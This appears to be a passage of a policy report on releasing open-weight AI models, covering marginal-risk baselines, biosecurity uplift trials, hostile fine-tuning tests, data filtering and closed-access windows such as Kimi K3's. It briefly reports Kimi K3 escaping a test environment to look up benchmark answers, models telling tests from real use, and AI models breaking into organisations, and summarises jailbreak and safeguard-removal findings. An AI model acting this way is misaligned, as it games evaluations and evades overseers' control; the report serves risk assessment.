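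The two findings are compatible. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, the chance of completing a biological attack depends on its hardest stage. At present that is the physical work, so a large improvement in planning may hardly change the overall chance of success. This is good support for the optimists, but the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and it tested novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

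A third experiment, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), did recruit people with a little training. The researchers asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans. For the biological plans, participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The model gave participants a confirmed and material advantage over an ordinary search engine only for radiological weapons. Its instructions sometimes matched an expert teacher's in the other fields too, so the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of added risk.

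All three biology experiments compared a model with the internet. The AI company Reflection instead compared its first open-weight model, Beam, with a rival open model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one user earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

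Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The low scores fit that conclusion, but there was no group without a model, and people who know so little at the start may fail whatever they use. Either model might have helped a biology student much more. The evidence from the penetration testers has the opposite gap, because nobody compared their model with an earlier one. A trial with three groups, one using no model, one using the best existing open model and one using the new model, would show both the total risk and how much of it the new release adds.

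### Choosing the baseline

The estimate of how much risk a release adds can depend on the baseline. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection compared. That is 30 points above 31%, which is itself better than the median expert biologist's score. But Beam adds almost nothing over GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7%, and Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", the rating it uses for models that add nothing material.

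Developers have not agreed on what to compare a new model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists baselines already in use, including earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

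Web search is the usual baseline in human experiments. It suits measuring how much language models in general have added to a danger, but it overstates how much a single new release adds, because a would-be attacker in late 2026 can already use many other models as well as a search engine.

**Existing open models** are a better comparison for a single release because they are just as permanent. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers compared the company's own open models with existing open and closed models to assess their worst-case risks. They said they gave extra weight to the change from existing technology because a developer can do so little after publication.

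**Closed models** belong in the baseline to the extent that people can get round their safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, which found the jailbreaks mentioned earlier, estimated what this would cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers built a toolkit that combines known tricks into new attacks, and ran it against four leading models. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, finding one for Grok cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000. A skilled attacker might succeed for less, and FAR.AI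 does not treat the $14,000 figure as proof of security.

An open model only as capable as Grok 4.5 would therefore have saved an attacker very little effort that month, while one as capable as Fable 5 would have removed a much larger obstacle. Optimists are right that a closed model with weak safeguards already poses much of the danger it would pose if it were open. In the computer-based biology study, too, almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

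But a jailbreak is a temporary weakness, since the company can patch its model, and FAR.AI found that defences already existed for every weakness it discovered. If a company fixes its model after three months, while an equivalent open model stays useful to attackers for two years, the closed model is an alternative for only an eighth of that time. Treating the closed model as a permanent baseline would also let a company justify an irreversible release by pointing to another company's carelessness. Reflection's definition of "Critical" cyber risk comes close to allowing this, because it covers only attacks that would have been impossible with a released open model or with a frontier model lacking robust safeguards.

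**A rival's coming release** is the most tempting baseline and the easiest to abuse. If a competitor will certainly publish an equivalent model next month, publishing now adds only a month of risk. But if two companies are each about to publish a dangerous model and each uses the other as its baseline, both can report adding almost no risk, even though together they create all of it. A company should weight a rival's release by its probability, as with r in the earlier worked example. A government with authority over both companies should not treat either release as inevitable, since it could delay both.

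### Small additions

The most serious objection to marginal risk applies even when everyone measures it honestly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound over successive releases into a large rise in total risk, even if each increase seems acceptable. Suppose ten releases each add 5% to the risk that existed just before them. Total risk is then

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

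times its original level, a rise of 63%. After 20 releases it is 2.65 times the original level. None of the developers has added more than 5%, and each can correctly say so.

The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that stays in a pan because the water heats up slowly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the problem is worse for open models because a company can withdraw a closed model if the total risk becomes too high, but an open model stays in the baseline permanently. It therefore rejects any policy that judges open releases only against earlier open releases.

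Additions of this size would also be nearly impossible to detect one at a time. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of people without a model succeeded at growing cells. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a 5% relative improvement on that rate would take about 5,000 people in each group, so a trial of normal size would find "no significant difference" after every release. But if the improvements compounded, the success rate after ten releases would be about 90%, and a comparison with people using no model would need only about two dozen people in each group. The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task ranged from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase, which shows how little a finding of no significant difference can rule out.

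Optimists have two answers. The first is that the added risks may not compound, because many releases duplicate each other. If a new model can only give the same help as the last one, the risk it adds is close to zero rather than 5%. This argument fits a release like Beam fairly well, but it doesn't fit a series in which each model is somewhat better than the one before, which is how the best open models have developed.

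The baseline can also go down. The 2025 safety report acknowledges that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even while models improve. In the example, defences would have to remove about 4.8% of the total risk between one release and the next to keep it level. That may be feasible in cybersecurity, where a defender can use a new model to find and fix flaws. It is harder in biology, where a response may require new vaccines or equipment. In either field, the optimistic case depends on defences improving enough, so somebody has to check whether total risk is staying level, which a comparison with the previous model cannot show.

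### One release or all releases

The appropriate baseline for deciding on a single release is what attackers could realistically use without it. That includes open models already in circulation, closed models for as long as their weaknesses are likely to last, and rival releases weighted by their probability. A world without AI is the wrong baseline because withholding one model would not remove the others.

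A policy covering all releases needs a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to set one. Analysts first use historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice to estimate how often an attack would happen and succeed without language models. They then estimate how much the models add. These estimates will be rough, particularly for attacks that have rarely or never happened, but the baseline does not rise each time someone releases a model.

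The government also has to decide how much total risk it will tolerate. Suppose it sets the limit at 50% above the fixed baseline. In the example, total risk is 48% above the baseline after eight releases and 55% after nine. The ninth developer would have to wait even though its model adds no more risk than each of the others did. That will seem unfair to the developer, but the alternative is to have no limit.

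The two baselines can also conflict in the opposite case, where total risk is already over the limit but the next model adds nothing to it. Blocking that model would lose its benefits without making anyone safer. The government would have to reduce the existing risk by other means, such as better defences, and hold back only the models that would increase it.

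## Testing a model before its weights are published

A government that wants to hold back only the models that would increase total risk must identify them before their weights are published. Evaluators usually test a model as its developer would offer it, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. That is a fair test of a closed model, but it covers an open model only as it is before an attacker modifies it.

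The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do. It sorts possible misusers into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on whatever they can download; skilled developers with a single server; professional teams that can retrain a whole model; and well-resourced actors whose money, data and expertise match a model developer's. Ordinary users benefit from the other groups' work, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, anyone can download it. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

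Refusals also hide what a model can do. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, as released, scored zero on a test of planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, the model beat the experts' score of about 20%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers software for measuring the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Z.ai and Concordia AI cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow, so a large model that refuses reliably may have more hidden ability than a small one.

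### The most dangerous version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker they imagined, who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which were probably better than those of most real attackers.

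First they trained the model until it refused almost nothing, while largely preserving its other abilities. Then they trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text.

They compared the results with three open models of the time and with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3.

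| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Planning biological attacks | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
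| Four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

The hacking version was barely better than the original model. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

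OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold called "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of High in both fields. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. These findings contributed to its decision to publish.

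The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training. It may also have understated what gpt-oss itself could do, because the training sets were small, the supporting software was basic, and the hacking exercises included no real, undiscovered software flaws.

It is also hard to tell how far below High the model was. OpenAI compared it with o3, which OpenAI itself had rated below High. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the model was probably close to the threshold. SecureBio provided some outside evidence, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision.

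According to the August 2026 edition of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have tested hostile fine-tuning before release and published the results.

### A model that refused nothing

In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI ran a simpler test on GLM-5.2 after its release. The Next Web reported that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which can serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

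Refusals would have made GLM-5.2 somewhat safer, because an ordinary user would have had to find a copy with the refusals removed, though a professional team could have made one easily. The model's capabilities therefore matter more than its refusals, and the evidence on them is less alarming. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved none of a set of multi-stage attack challenges, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in.

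CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. By then, even a very bad result could only have served as a warning about later models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete working exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

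According to Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI, selected security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Testing can prevent harm only if the developer is prepared to withhold the weights after a bad result.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Safeguards that attackers could not train away would make it easier for developers to publish capable models safely. Researchers who try to make an already trained model forget dangerous knowledge often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of hostile examples or more. But other teams have broken even the best of these methods within several hundred training steps (single updates to the model's weights).

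Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. In the 2025 experiments mentioned earlier, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about such threats, and they performed as well as ordinary models on unrelated tasks. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

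A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This is a serious weakness in the defence now that models routinely search the web. A model that knows nothing about a field may search for information about it badly, as human novices do, but researchers have not properly tested this on large models.

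A defence that survives 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may still be cheap to attack. *Open Technical Problems* estimates that fine-tuning on that scale may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training text may be harder, but it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest thing to a frontier-scale trial of filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several sets of biology data. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology tests. This shows that a developer can filter its data and gain very little, but it doesn't refute the 2025 experiments, because halving the data is much weaker than removing it.

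Filtering has worked best when researchers removed material covering a whole scientific field, and it has done little to stop simple behaviours such as toxic language. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter that hinders attackers may also hinder defenders.

Modular training could reduce that drawback by letting a developer offer the dangerous knowledge to some users and not to others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds small blocks of extra weights throughout a model, with one set for each dangerous field. When the model trains on virology, the training mainly changes the virology blocks and sometimes leaves the general weights untouched. Deleting those blocks afterwards removes most of what the model learned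 about virology. A developer could publish the weights without those blocks and give the complete model only to vetted laboratories.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models of 800 million parameters, with separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting the blocks worked nearly as well as never training on the material. The resulting models also resisted hostile fine-tuning well, whereas a model that had unlearned the same material through a conventional method recovered almost all of it. GRAM also worked better than filtering when half the training data was not labelled by field. This is useful because nobody can label internet-sized collections of text perfectly.

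They then trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. After the virology blocks were removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size at virology. But the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms, which is what an attacker needs. The tests also measured how well the models predicted text, which is quite different from helping a user with a task. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

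GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in either set of experiments, and nobody appears to have repeated the results at near that size. A failed attempt would be expensive, because a developer might discover the failure only at the end of training and have to start again. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. In a July 2026 statement calling for mandatory safety tests, Anthropic nevertheless mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

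### What a test cannot anticipate

A reassuring test result applies only to the kind of attacker the testers had in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe this attacker before testing, under six headings: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers write before a trial. Writing the description first would make it harder for a developer to choose an attacker too weak to cause trouble after testing is done.

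OpenAI was fairly specific about the skill and money its hypothetical attacker would have, but much less specific about the time. Time may be the most important factor for open weights, because an attacker can keep a copy for years and use it with tools and methods invented later.

New tools could make an old model more dangerous without changing its weights. The gpt-oss tests used a browser, a terminal and fairly simple supporting software. Researchers had already found that software that tracks a long task and divides it among several AI agents can improve results. Such software might help with the poor time management that limited gpt-oss in the hacking tests. It might also help GLM-5.2 complete the attacks it could only begin in Irregular's tests.

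Attackers will also have new ways of changing the weights. Most tampering tests focus on fine-tuning, but people can also merge a model with another, remove parts of it or train it on a different model's answers. A safeguard that withstands one kind of change may fail against another. Testers cannot try every combination of even today's methods, and attackers can use a method invented in 2028 on weights published in 2026.

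Cheaper computing will let more people make these attempts. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional hacking puzzles. That many tries against a live system would probably attract attention, but someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can try as often as they can afford. If computing costs also halved every year, a fine-tuning attack that costs a million dollars today would cost $125,000 in three years, which many more groups could pay.

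Testers can also fail to bring out abilities that a model has, which is known as weak elicitation. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong instructions, tools or training. Either could explain Irregular's results for GLM-5.2. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable indication of their behaviour elsewhere. Even a test with hostile fine-tuning therefore shows only the minimum that an attacker could achieve with the weights.

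Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". After extensive tests, for example, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model is closed, Anthropic can still restrict it if new evidence appears.

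Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend allowing for this uncertainty with a margin of safety, so an ability that is acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous to release in an open one. The right margin is hard to determine. OpenAI's hostile training greatly improved gpt-oss's biology scores, partly by removing refusals, but hardly changed its hacking scores, so a margin based on the hacking results would have been much too narrow for biology.

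## Running a period of closed access before release

A developer unsure what its tests missed can offer the model as a service before deciding whether to release the weights. During this period, it can watch how people use the model, improve the safeguards, and shut the service down if something goes wrong. Outside experts can also run their own tests.

A careful developer would first write down which findings would make it delay or withhold the weights, and set a date for the decision. It would then offer access to the model without releasing the weights, keep records of use, and give outside testers enough access to look for dangerous abilities. On the chosen date, it would publish the weights, extend the period of closed access, or keep the model closed. The date should be for a decision rather than publication, because a company that has promised the weights on a particular day will find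 it awkward to withhold them.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use its new language model, GPT-2, to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the model over nine months, in what it called a staged release. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

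OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, by model size, so access was not quite closed before the full release. Anyone could download the smaller versions and run them privately, so OpenAI had no logs of their use. Its staff instead watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw some people discuss misusing GPT-2, but those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by May. The staff found no direct misuse on any forum they could read. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state-backed groups, which had the most resources and motivation to misuse the model, were much harder to observe.

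OpenAI learned more from research than from watching forums. It gave four research institutions access to GPT-2 under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, though it had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

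OpenAI therefore published a model it knew people could misuse, partly because it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was doing so and partly because the model seemed only slightly more persuasive than the one already available. The second reason is a marginal-risk argument that uses OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline, so risk could still accumulate over several releases even if each adds only a little.

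Other developers built similar models during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One group published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI completed its schedule mainly to give the field a full example of a staged release.

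*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the early reaction of academics in the field to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as largely negative, with some suspecting that OpenAI wanted publicity. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI also staged the release of its model Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

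### Eleven days for Kimi K3

A more recent case came much closer to a true period of closed access. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a service, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but trailed Claude Fable 5.

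On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, its US government counterpart, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The most serious possible outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a model has to attack in 32 steps. The table includes the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

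| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Reaching step 17 is less progress than it sounds, because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed (2026) explained. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, since the true success rate could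 be anything from below 1% to about 45%.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The evaluators had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. For an ordinary malicious user, the gap between K3 and the US models was therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

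Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment and on the deadline it had set. Nothing made public suggests that the assessment affected the release. Moonshot may have found the results reassuring, because K3 was far behind the best closed models. But K3 also beat GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, so its release increased the hacking capability that anyone could download. UK AISI and CAISI made no recommendation about publication in their report, and neither had authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

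The assessment was also narrower than the institutes wanted. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone. They reported no biology tests and no hostile fine-tuning. AISI had said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that it would test K3 with the broader set of tests it had used on GLM-5.2, but only after Moonshot published the weights. It does not appear to have released the results.

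K3 also drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the model's successor.

Moonshot launched that successor as a service on 23 October, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. This time the company had removed hacking material from the training data. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions and 33.3% for K3. The precautions therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement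 over K3.

Moonshot deserves some credit for this, but it took these precautions in training, before the closed-access period began. Outsiders also had trouble checking the effect. Maier (2026) goes a little too far in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* in writing that nobody outside the company could verify its figures until it published the weights, since evaluators had managed to test K3 as a service. But they could not compare K3.1 Pro with a version that Moonshot had not offered to the public.

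### What a clean record proves

A developer may reach the end of a closed window without having seen any serious harm. How reassuring this is depends partly on simple statistics. Suppose the developer monitors n uses of the model and finds no incidents. If the true rate is p incidents per use, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that

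p ≤ 3/n

If a million uses produce no incidents, the incident rate could still be as high as three in a million, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a billion uses of private copies would cause 3,000 incidents. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion uses without an incident.

This limit is too low, because the formula works only if staff notice every incident. If they notice only one in ten, the limit rises from 3,000 to 30,000. The formula also requires each use to be independent, but one criminal might send thousands of harmful requests while most customers send none. Counting customers instead of uses is therefore safer. If a million clean uses came from 10,000 customers, up to 3 in 10,000 similar people might still misuse the model, or 300 in a million.

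Finding one incident in a million uses would raise the limit only slightly, from 3 in a million to about 4.7 in a million. But the incident might reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for, and if it was serious enough, the developer could reasonably withhold the weights because of it.

A period of closed access is much better at exposing common problems than rare ones. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a million uses will almost certainly reveal it. Meta withdrew a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days after users pointed out risks such as disinformation, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

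### Who uses the service

Even billions of harmless uses during closed access would not show how people behave with private copies, because the two groups of users differ. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records and can close accounts. If the developer has announced that it will release the weights, that person can wait for them. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter published four days after K3's launch, reported that the weights would be available within weeks.

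People with private copies can also do things that customers of the service cannot, such as fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals or running it for months on one target. Suppose incidents are therefore 100 times as common in private use as in monitored use. The upper limit after a million clean monitored uses would then be 300,000 incidents in a billion private uses, instead of 3,000. The multiplier could just as well be 10 or 1,000, and the developer cannot tell which from its logs.

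Testers can avoid this problem by attempting the misuse themselves. UK AISI and CAISI learned more about K3's use in an attack from ten attempts on a simulated network than they would have from a million ordinary conversations. A developer should therefore use the closed-access period mainly for testing, and give outside experts a version without refusals and the means to fine-tune it. Ordinary use during this period can also reveal reasons to delay publication, but a clean record is only a weak reason to go ahead.

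### How long to wait

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that staged releases have no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. UK AISI and CAISI completed a preliminary cyber assessment of K3 in only a week, but discovering an incident can take longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its own models had attacked three organisations. Both companies learned of the breaches only days or weeks after they happened, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). If a similar breach had happened on the first day of K3's window and taken two weeks to discover, the weights would already have been public by then.

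The invented figures in the earlier worked example give a rough idea of the trade-off. In that example, society lost 4 units of benefit during a six-month closed period. It would lose about 0.7 units in a one-month period, which with no rival would be worthwhile even if testers caught only about 4% of dangers. Extending the period from one month to six would be worthwhile only if testers caught roughly another 15 to 18% of all dangers in the extra time. If a rival had an even chance of publishing an equivalent model, they would have to catch about twice that share. A short closed period is therefore easy to justify for a model that might be dangerous, but each further month needs a specific purpose, such as running a laboratory trial or repairing a flaw that testers have found.

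A longer period of closed access also gives people more time to leak or steal the weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. OpenAI faced a similar risk with GPT-2, because each additional research partner made a leak or a hack more likely. Outside testers need enough access to find problems, but the developer may have to provide that access on its own servers instead of handing over the weights.

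### What a window costs

The worked example already includes the loss to people whose needs a hosted service can't meet. These include some safety researchers, such as AISI's Model Transparency team, whose work sometimes requires access to the weights.

A compulsory period of closed access may burden small developers more than large ones. Moonshot already sells access to its models, so it can earn money while the weights are private. A university group that normally just uploads a file would have to rent servers, store records and pay people to read them. Arranging outside access also takes work. OpenAI negotiated at length with each prospective GPT-2 partner, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that the field could instead vet researchers once and let them use several models on the same terms. A government could also run a shared testing service for small developers.

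Competition makes developers reluctant to delay release. A company that holds back its weights for three months may lose users to a rival that does not. OpenAI had little idea how soon others would match GPT-2, since research groups keep unpublished work private. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would remove much of this pressure, because none of them would fall behind the others by waiting.

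### Proposals for compulsory windows

The NTIA included compulsory staged release among the options it considered for open models. A footnote in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* quotes a proposal from Anthony Barrett's response to the agency's request for comments. Barrett proposed that developers keep the weights private until they had offered controlled access for "a sufficient time period" without substantial risks or harms emerging, and were confident enough in their management of the remaining risks. The quoted passage gives no length for this period. The rule of three suggests that no practical length would be sufficient if the developer relied only on the absence of harm, so the decision to release would have to depend mainly on the second condition, confidence in risk management.

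In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that leading developers share their models, both open and closed, with a new standards body for expert review up to 30 days before release, as Clark reports. The reviews would be voluntary at first and could become a legal requirement once the tests had proved effective. Executive Order 14409 also provides for 30 days of government access. Hassabis's proposal sets no minimum period, however, so the developer of an open model could comply by submitting it a few days before publishing the weights.

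The NTIA listed several objections to restricting weights. Restrictions could slow research, make AI models harder for outsiders to examine, and lead investment and skilled people to move to countries with looser rules. The risk would also persist if developers elsewhere kept publishing. All but the last of these objections are much weaker against a 30-day delay than against a ban. A foreign developer could still publish an equivalent model during those 30 days. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, so a compulsory delay in the United States could be challenged on those grounds.

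Enforcement is the biggest obstacle. A government can impose a period of closed access on developers within its jurisdiction, but the United States could not have required Moonshot to keep K3 closed until August. Just Security proposes making access to the US market conditional on safety tests for all capable models, including Chinese ones. That would give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate, and the K3 assessment shows that American officials can test a Chinese model before its weights are public. But if Moonshot released the weights anyway, the rule would stop law-abiding American companies from using the model but do little to stop a criminal who had a copy.

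China has more direct power over its developers. As Just Security points out, a company must already submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public there, though officials use that review to enforce rules on content. They could add tests for hacking and biological risks and require the developer to keep the weights private until the tests were complete. American and Chinese regulators would each have to trust the other to enforce such a rule, because a single uncooperative developer could publish a comparable model while everyone else waited.

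A rule requiring a period of closed access would also have to specify when the period starts. If it started on the day the closed version launched publicly, a developer could use up most of it before giving evaluators adequate access. It would be better to start the period when evaluators receive a version they can test fully, including without its refusals, and to forbid the developer from promising a release date for the weights until the evaluators have reported.

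## Measuring how soon open models match closed ones

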